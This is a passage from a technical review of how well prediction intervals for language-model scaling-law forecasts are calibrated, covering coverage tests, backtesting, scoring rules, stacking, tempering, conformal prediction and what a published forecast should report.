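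The extrapolations are also fairly short. The simulated curves span a factor of 100 in scale, including both the observed part and the target, so the extrapolation ratio in training was below 100 and usually far below it. A direct comparison with a frontier forecast is difficult because the measures of scale differ, but these results do not test the ratios of 300 or more that forecasters want.

### Tests that report coverage

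Two other studies compare intervals with outcomes more directly. Both predict benchmark scores instead of loss, and neither averages over scaling-law forms.

| Forecast | Stated | Achieved | Distance extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural predictor with token losses | 80% | 77.6% | Up to 5 times the compute already used |
| Neural predictor without token losses | 80% | 74.6% | Up to 5 times the compute already used |
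| Latent-variable framework | 95% | Nearly all outcomes | About 4 to 10 times the size of the largest smaller relative |

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network to predict a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks over the last 80% of a training run from its accuracies over the first 20%. The full version also uses the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 words of text. They trained the network on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

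The network predicts five quantiles of the future accuracy, including the 10th and 90th percentiles. In training, the penalties for predicting too high and too low depend on the quantile. For the 90th percentile, an outcome above the prediction is penalized nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the best prediction is the value that 10% of outcomes exceed. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should therefore contain 80% of outcomes, without assuming a functional form or prior.

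This worked fairly well. The full version missed 22.4% of outcomes instead of the intended 20%, and the version without token losses missed 25.4%. The tests included random seeds and a training dataset that were new to the network, and models with up to 12 billion parameters. One of these models, OLMo-Hybrid-7B, had a different architecture from the models in the training data.

The network learned the size of its errors from many completed runs, with targets at the same relative distances as those in the test. A frontier forecaster lacks this advantage because there are no completed runs at ten or a hundred times the largest compute anyone has used. The 77.6% coverage is an average over many tasks and correlated checkpoints, and coverage for an unfamiliar kind of model could be well below it.

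Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used public leaderboard scores for 285 models from 170 families across 12 benchmarks. The framework gives each model four hidden skills, which depend on its size, its number of training tokens and a random effect shared by its family. Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of these skills. To build an interval, they draw the parameters from their estimated distribution and the family effect from its posterior, then simulate a score. They repeat this many times and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated scores as the interval's endpoints.

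In a test on eleven held-out models, nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores. But the training data included smaller models from the same families, such as Llama 3 8B when the target was Llama 3 70B. It also included models from other families with up to 180 billion parameters, so the targets were within the range of sizes in the fit. Each prediction was therefore for a known family at a size where other families already had results, and a frontier forecast has no such results to use.

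Wide intervals also contributed to this success on some benchmarks, particularly GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise smoothly with size. Most of the width came from the assumed scatter of individual scores, and little came from uncertainty about the parameters. If this holds at larger scales, the framework's intervals will depend more on how well it describes that scatter than on how well it estimates the scaling curve.

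The same paper tested confidence intervals for the parameters on simulated data, where the framework was correct by construction. For the effects of size and data on the skills, coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 91% to 100%. But for one benchmark's intercept, coverage fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. The paper suggests that computational difficulty may be responsible. A small error in the estimate matters more as extra data narrow the interval.

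### The Chinchilla confidence intervals

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the additive Chinchilla scaling law to data reconstructed from published charts and found that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

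The resampling method explains a small part of this. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the runs, and took the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates. Any two subsets share most of their runs, so the estimates vary too little. For a roughly linear estimator and subsets drawn without replacement, the standard deviation across refits is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5 times the true standard error. An interval labeled 80% would then have about 48% coverage, even if the law had the correct form and the errors were independent.

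These were confidence intervals for parameters, so their errors do not establish the coverage of intervals for forecast loss. Still, a widely used scaling law had badly wrong intervals for two years without its point estimates looking obviously absurd.

### Long extrapolations that report only point errors

The particle-physics study *Predict before you train* uses the same resampling method for its exponents but gives no interval for its predicted losses. It fitted the additive law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, and then trained five larger models.

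| Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

All five predictions were within 1% of the actual loss, but the losses hardly varied between models, so guessing 0.77 for every model would have come within about 2%. The largest error was on the shortest extrapolation, which suggests that differences between individual runs contributed more to the error than extrapolating did.

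The training recipe also changed. The small runs used batches of 512 jets, and the study kept the best result from several learning rates and seeds at each combination. The large runs used batches of 16,384 and one learning rate. They also went through the data about 2.8 times, while no small run completed one pass. Repeating data tends to lower the training loss, which the study measured, so some of the agreement could come from errors that canceled out.

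Intervals of ±1% would have contained all five losses, ±0.5% would have contained four, and ±0.1% would have contained two. The five predictions share one fitted curve, so they are not independent. Even if they were, five hits out of five would be weak evidence of good coverage, because intervals with only 55% coverage would contain all five losses 5% of the time.

The resampled range for the data exponent, 0.057 to 0.063, can be used to estimate roughly how wide a reasonable prediction interval would be. If only this exponent varies and the curve keeps its height near the middle of the fitted data, the predicted loss of the largest model ranges from about 0.746 to 0.764. That range contains the measured loss, and similar ranges contain the measured losses of the other four models, though only just for the smallest. These ranges leave out uncertainty about the functional form and most of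 the other parameters.

The successful extrapolation also did not settle where the curve levels off. The study used a curve with a floor near zero. A curve with a floor of 0.2, about the highest the study's fit allowed, would predict a loss only about 0.7% higher for the largest model if it had the same height and slope near the middle of the fitted data. Both predictions are therefore within 1% of the measured loss. With a million times more data, the two curves would predict losses of roughly 0.35 and 0.41, so a forecaster cannot assume that success at a ratio of 113 will carry over to much larger ratios.

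Marin's Delphi forecast, at an extrapolation ratio of 300, is stronger evidence about point accuracy because the team registered it in advance. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits for Delphi's small runs, so one result isn't enough to tell whether the forecast was accurate because the fitting method reliably chooses good curves or partly by luck.

OpenAI and Meta have published forecasts that extrapolate much further than Delphi's, but neither company gave a probability interval, so the forecasts can't be used to test coverage. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss, made shortly after training began. The forecast used a power law with a floor, fitted to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and OpenAI calls it highly accurate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a benchmark forecast over four orders of magnitude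 of compute, which slightly underestimated the final model's performance.

### Why published successes may be a selected sample

Developers have more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed. Suppose a method's 90% intervals actually have 70% coverage, and developers publish 95% of the forecasts whose intervals contained the result but only 40% of those whose intervals missed it. Coverage would then appear to be about 85% among published forecasts. Point forecasts have the same problem, since a developer who tries several curves may report only the one that came closest.

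Selection can also happen when researchers assemble a benchmark. Lee and colleagues removed two curves from ColPret by hand, one because it was too noisy and the other because its loss leveled off. Removing two curves out of 194 hardly affects an average. But an interval has to allow for noise and unexpected flattening, so removing many such curves would make coverage look better than it is.

Registering a forecast before the run starts, as Marin did, prevents a developer from changing or quietly dropping it later. Selection can still occur, because teams that expect their runs to scale predictably may be more willing to register forecasts. Marin's forecasts also came from a few related projects that shared many engineers and methods, so they provide less evidence about other developers' forecasts than their number suggests.

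## Checking and correcting an interval before relying on it

The closest existing test, by Lee and colleagues, did not average the functional forms and used short extrapolations. A forecaster who wants to rely on a 90% interval therefore has to test the procedure that produced it.

### A backtest with finished runs

A backtest treats large runs that have already finished as if they were still in the future:

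1. Fix the forms, the priors, the noise model and the rule for dropping small runs.
2. Take a finished family of runs and hide every run above a chosen cut-off in compute.
3. Fit the forms to the remaining runs, compute the weights, and write down the combined forecast for one of the hidden runs.
4. Compare the forecast with that run's actual loss.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs and other model families.

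The hidden run should lie about as far beyond the cut-off as the real target lies beyond the largest available run. Few suites are wide enough. Testing at an extrapolation ratio of 300 with a fitting range that spans a factor of 100 requires runs that span a factor of 30,000. Marin's Delphi suite spans a factor of about 33,000, which allows just one such test. In a suite that runs from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs, the same extrapolation ratio would leave a factor of only about 3 for the fit.

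Leaving out one model size at a time is easier but mostly tests interpolation. *M3* (2026), a paper on a generative model of financial trading, removes each of five model sizes in turn and predicts its losses from the other four, with an average error of 0.66%. Only one of the five tests extrapolates upward, from 366 million parameters to 1.27 billion.

A forecaster who hides a run also has to remove its close relatives from the fitting data. When Cai and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, they removed the base model of that size and everything derived from it from their predictor's training data. A forecaster who changes the priors or the set of functional forms after seeing the misses can no longer use those model families as a test, and needs new ones to check the revised procedure.

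### What to record

Counting how often the 90% interval contains the actual loss can miss a bad forecast, since a mixture can be too narrow in the middle and still wide enough at the ends. A better check is to record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each actual loss fell. These percentiles give the coverage at every level, and for a calibrated method they spread evenly from 0 to 100.

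They also show whether the misses are above or below the intervals. If errors were equally likely to go either way, six independent misses would all fall on the same side only once in 32 times. Six losses above their intervals would therefore suggest that the fitted curves fall too far, perhaps because their floors are too low. Correcting the curves would help more than widening the intervals on both sides.

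The width needs recording too, because an interval from 0 to 10 nats would contain every result. A proper scoring rule combines width and accuracy in one number, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. One such rule is the log score, which is the log likelihood from the previous section under another name. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, use the interval score:

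score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

Lower scores are better, and the last term is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, each nat between the outcome and the nearest endpoint adds 20 to the score when the outcome falls outside. The interval of 2.31 to 2.53 from the hypothetical example would score 0.22 for an outcome inside it and 1.22 for an outcome of 2.58.

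The table gives average scores when the forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.010 nats.

| Standard deviation the forecaster states | Coverage of the 90% interval | Interval score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 59% | 0.063 | 2.38 |
| 0.010 | 90% | 0.041 | 3.19 |
| 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.066 | 2.87 |

The interval score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence about equally, while the log score penalizes overconfidence more. Such scores cannot replace the coverage record, as the previous section showed for log likelihood.

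### How little a short record proves

Suppose all ten intervals in a test contain the outcome. If the cases are independent and the true coverage is c, the probability of this is c^10, which is about 5% when c is 0.74. Ten hits in ten are therefore compatible with coverage as low as 74%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

Raising that lower limit to 90% takes 29 straight hits, and a method with exactly 90% coverage would produce that streak only 5% of the time. A backtest is therefore more useful for detecting bad intervals than for confirming good ones. The next table shows how many misses would count against a claim of 90% coverage at the 5% level, and how often a method with lower coverage would reach that number.

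| Independent forecasts | Misses needed | Chance of detection if coverage is 80% | Chance of detection if coverage is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Forecasts from one family of runs are not independent, partly because forecasts at different cut-offs reuse many of the same small runs. The earlier formula for correlated checkpoints gives a rough correction. Suppose a forecaster makes six forecasts in each of five families, and hits within a family have a correlation of 0.6. The 30 forecasts are then worth about 7.5 independent ones. If all 30 are hits, the lower limit on coverage is about 67%, compared with about 90% if the forecasts were independent. Adding a family increases the effective number of independent forecasts much more than adding a cut-off does.

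A good record at a short distance is also weak evidence of good coverage at a long one. For the made-up curve with a floor of 2 nats and an exponent of 0.10, a forecaster might use a power law without a floor that passes through the true values at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs. At 10^22, a ratio of 10, this forecast is too low by 0.03 nats, about one standard deviation of run noise. A 90% interval that allows only for that noise has 75% coverage, and ten independent tests would have only about a one-in-five chance of revealing the shortfall in coverage. At 10^24, a ratio of 1,000, the forecast is too low by 0.14 nats and coverage is about 0.1%.

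### Stacking

If a backtest shows that the weights favor the wrong forms, the forecaster can choose them by predictive performance instead. Stacking finds the weights that maximize the log score of the mixture on hidden runs:

Σ_i log [Σ_k w_k p_k(L_i)]

Here p_k(L_i) is the predictive density of form k at the hidden loss L_i, computed without using L_i. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

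Stacking can keep more than one form in the mixture indefinitely because the sum over forms is inside the logarithm. Suppose form A gives a density of 30 to each of six hidden losses and 3 to each of the other four, while form B gives 3 to each of the six and 30 to each of the four. Multiplying the densities, as a marginal likelihood does, favors A by 100 to 1. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.62 and B a weight of 0.38, roughly the share of losses each form predicted well.

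The stacking weights depend on which runs are hidden. Standard cross-validation hides runs at random, so most hidden runs have fitted runs both above and below them. Bryant and Liu tested the same forms with random folds and with roughly the top tenth of runs by compute held out. The table shows errors in log loss on the Chinchilla data and on small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The Muennighoff form extends the additive law to repeated data.

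| Form | Chinchilla, random folds | Chinchilla, largest runs | TinyStories, random folds | TinyStories, largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| Muennighoff | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Farseer | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.258 | 0.127 |
| Bryant and Liu | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.183 |

Among these four, Bryant and Liu's form went from worst to best on the Chinchilla data and from best to worst on TinyStories. Bad luck in some folds contributed a lot to its poor average with random folds on the Chinchilla data, since the error ranged from 0.005 to 0.090. Even so, a forecaster should score stacking on runs larger than those in the fit, by a ratio as close as possible to that of the actual forecast.

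Stacking assumes that the forms that predict best in the backtest will also predict best at the target. It cannot correct the error when every form misses on the same side, and weights estimated from a handful of hidden runs are noisy. Qu and colleagues give examples using related methods, including one that chooses weights by leave-one-out squared error. Estimated weights beat equal weights for house prices in Taipei, but equal weights did better for stock-market returns. With only a few hidden runs, it is sensible to compare the stacked result with one that gives equal weight to distinct families of curves.

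### Tempering

Tempering still weights the forms by marginal likelihood, but raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. This multiplies every difference in log likelihood by η, which slows the concentration of weights that Oelrich and colleagues found to be overconfident. It also widens the uncertainty in each form's parameters by a factor of about 1/√η.

When measurements share errors, the power η can be interpreted as the equivalent number of independent measurements divided by the actual number. In the earlier example, 500 checkpoints carried as much information as 61 independent measurements, which suggests setting η to 61/500, or about 0.12. A log-likelihood advantage of 25 then shrinks to 3, and odds of 7 × 10^10 to 1 become 20 to 1. The forecaster should leave the target run's noise unchanged, because tempering corrects for overcounted evidence and the target is still a single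 run.

A simpler version leaves each fit unchanged and tempers only the weights, by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling. Cham and colleagues did this for equations that language models proposed to describe data from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. For each of 109 problems, they kept up to 24 equations, fitted them to 3,200 observations and approximated the marginal likelihoods with BIC. They measured how concentrated the weights were by the effective number of equations, 1/Σw², which is 1 when a single equation has all the weight. Its median was 1.00 before tempering. They needed values of τ with medians between 700 and 1,900 to raise it to 8.4, because the log marginal likelihoods differed by thousands.

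They used the tempered weights only to measure disagreement between equations, and kept the original weights for the point forecast. Coverage changed little as the target effective number of equations varied from 2 to 24. A forecaster with no principled way to choose τ may therefore not need to choose it precisely, although this may not carry over to scaling laws, where the sets of equations are usually smaller and the data noisier.

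Tempering fails if the forms that regain weight are bad, and in the limit the weights return to the prior weights regardless of the data. It also restores weight to duplicate forms. In one biology problem, the five highest-weighted equations were the same function written in five ways. A tempered interval has no guaranteed coverage either, so a forecaster who picks η or τ by backtest still needs to test the result on separate families.

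### A discrepancy term that grows with distance

Reweighting cannot help when the truth lies outside all the forecasts. A discrepancy term allows for that by adding an unknown departure from the fitted curve:

L(x) = f(x; θ) + δ(x) + run noise

The departure δ(x) has mean zero and a standard deviation that increases with distance beyond the fitted runs, measured in factors of ten. If it grows by 0.01 nats per factor of ten, it reaches 0.025 nats at 300 times the scale of the largest fitted run. If the rest of the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.020 nats, the combined standard deviation is 0.032, and the 90% interval widens from ±0.033 to ±0.053 nats.

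The backtest can estimate the departure at short distances, but the forecaster has to assume how it grows with distance. Suppose the departure has a standard deviation of 0.010 nats at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 1,000, the standard deviation would be 0.017 if it grows with the square root of the number of factors of ten, 0.030 if it grows in proportion to that number, and 0.090 if it grows with its square. Tests at ratios of 3, 10 and 30 can help the forecaster choose among these assumptions, but a few noisy errors at each ratio will not be enough to decide.

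Pfister and Bühlmann derive similarly widening bounds without using a probability distribution. Their bounds meet within the data and widen beyond it, so they can surround any fitted curve. Bounds that limit the slope widen roughly in proportion to the distance from the data, and bounds that limit the curvature widen with the square of that distance. As the made-up curve showed, both kinds can fail to contain an ordinary scaling law.

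The assumption that the discrepancy has a mean of zero can also fail. If the fitted curves always fall too far, the discrepancy should have a positive mean, and a term symmetric about zero puts half its extra width on the wrong side. The term also has to be flexible enough to add uncertainty at the target but not so flexible that it absorbs the misfit inside the fitting range, which would make poor functional forms look acceptable.

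### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the width of the interval directly from past forecast errors. Given m past errors, the forecaster sorts their absolute sizes and finds the one in position

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The interval is the new forecast plus or minus the k-th smallest of m past absolute errors. Its coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past errors and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error with probability at least k/(m + 1). The guarantee does not require any of the averaged scaling-law forms to be correct.

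A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors. With nine, k is 9, so the largest past error sets the width and coverage is 9/10. With eight, k would also be 9, but there is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval would keep the guarantee. An interval from nine errors can still have true coverage well below 90%, because the 90% is an average over possible sets of past errors. One set in 20 would give true coverage below 72%. With 99 errors, one set in 20 would give true coverage below about 85%.

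Bryant and Liu adapted this method to scaling laws by collecting errors from extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit a functional form to the lowest 40%, and record its error on every run above the cut. They then raise the cut by five percentage points and repeat, up to 85%. They set the band around a new forecast so that 5% of the pooled errors fall beyond each end. The band can be asymmetric, but the method needs at least 19 errors.

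Bryant and Liu drew such bands for four forms on the Chinchilla data. On the Farseer data, they fitted three forms to 400 combinations of model size and data, then predicted the losses of seven larger runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run. Their own form and the Farseer form gave predictions close to the measured losses, with narrow bands. The additive law's predictions were too high, and its band was wider, as it should be for a form with larger past errors. Bryant and Liu do not report the share of outcomes that fell inside the bands, so these results illustrate the method but do not establish its coverage.

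This procedure produces fewer independent errors than the total count. Ten cuts produce about 3.75 errors per run, or about 1,500 from the Farseer data, but these come from ten overlapping fits to one family, and each of the largest runs contributes ten errors. The pool also mixes short extrapolations with longer ones, so for a target far beyond the data, most of the pooled errors would come from much easier forecasts.

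Exchangeability fails in that case. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats at a ratio of 10 and 0.03 at a ratio of 1,000, a conformal interval built from errors at the smaller ratio has about 42% coverage at the larger one. Cham and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their equations. They set a fixed width using held-out points inside the range of the data, where coverage was close to 90%, and tested it beyond that range. They also tried a width that varies with the disagreement between equations. The table gives coverage beyond the range for their search methods and for two existing equation-finding programs.

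| Source of the equations | Fixed width | Width scaled by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 67% | 91% |
| Search with feedback on earlier fits | 63% | 96% |
| LLM-SR, best 24 equations | 64% | 93% |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 37% | 76% |

To scale the width, they divided each past error by the weighted spread of the equations' predictions at that point. They then found the conformal multiplier for these ratios and multiplied the spread at the new point by it. The point forecasts did not change. Coverage still fell below 88% on 9 to 41 of the 109 problems, depending on the source of the equations. For the basic search, the median interval score was slightly worse with scaling (0.0192 against 0.0173), but chance could explain the difference. They also tried giving more weight to past errors near the new region. In the basic search, that lowered coverage on the development problems from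 61% to between 36% and 44%.

To apply the scaled version to training runs, the forecaster needs to include run noise in the scale, both inside the fitting range and at the target. Inside the fitting range, plausible scaling laws may differ by only 0.002 nats while runs scatter by 0.005. Dividing the errors by 0.002 gives a multiplier of about 4, so a spread of 0.10 at the target would produce an interval of ±0.41. With run noise included, the multiplier is about 1.5 and the interval is ±0.15. The standard deviation of the Bayesian average is a natural scale because it already includes both noise and disagreement. Another candidate is the range of forecasts from near-optimal fits, which Mlodozeniec and Frei's method bounds at a single target without mapping every such fit.

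### Conformal intervals for averaged models

Two 2025 papers combine conformal prediction with model averaging. Qu and colleagues compute the Bayesian weights and average parameter values from half the data, then set the interval's width from forecast errors on the other half. If the observations are exchangeable, coverage is at least the stated level even when every model is wrong. If the errors are also continuous, coverage exceeds that level by at most 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of observations in the half used to set the width. For time series, they prove that coverage approaches the stated level in large samples if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior does not change over time. In simulations with 150 observations and 16 wrong models, several non-Bayesian ways of choosing the weights gave coverage close to the stated level.

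*CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) uses all the data for fitting. It adds a candidate outcome to the data, recomputes the averaged predictive density of every observation, and rejects the candidate if its density ranks among the lowest. Ranking by density allows the accepted outcomes to form separate regions, which would help when two scaling laws give very different forecasts. If the true model is in the set being averaged, the accepted region approaches the smallest possible size as data accumulate. The method's 80% regions reached the stated coverage in simulations and on California house prices, while ordinary Bayesian regions mostly covered more than 80% of outcomes.

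Neither guarantee applies to extrapolation along one curve, because those tests drew the new cases from the same population as the old ones, and losses that fall with scale are not stationary.

Exchangeability is more plausible between model families. A forecaster could take the absolute error of one Bayesian average forecast from each of many finished families, all at the same extrapolation ratio, and divide it by that forecast's stated standard deviation. If the largest of nine such scaled errors is 2.9, the corrected 90% interval is the new forecast plus or minus 2.9 stated standard deviations, instead of the 1.6 used for a normal distribution. Like a hierarchical prior, this method assumes that the new family is typical of the old ones. Nine independent families would also be hard to find at an extrapolation ratio of 300. Still, of the corrections, this one uses evidence about long extrapolations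 most directly.

### What a published forecast should state

Readers can judge an interval only if they know which sources of uncertainty it includes. *M3* states that its parameter intervals take the form of the law as given and leave out variation between runs, because it has one measured loss per configuration. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fits its laws to smaller training budgets, tests them on larger ones, and states that its intervals for the average error leave out both training seeds and the fit itself. A forecast from Bayesian model averaging should come with the following, published before the large run starts:

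- **Forms:** every equation in the set, how the forecaster grouped them and the prior probability of each.
- **Priors:** the full prior on every parameter, with units, and the interval under at least one reasonable alternative, especially for late breaks.
- **Noise model:** the assumed error distribution, the source of the noise estimate, and whether the interval is for the curve or for a single run.
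- **Cut-offs:** which runs and checkpoints the fit includes, and how the forecast changes with other choices.
- **Weights:** the weight of each form, the method of computing it, and any stacking or tempering.
- **Separate forecasts:** each form's own interval at the target, so that readers can see any disagreement that the weights have hidden.
- **Backtest record:** every test, including failures, with its model family, extrapolation ratio, interval, outcome and score, and a note of which tests the forecaster used to adjust the method.
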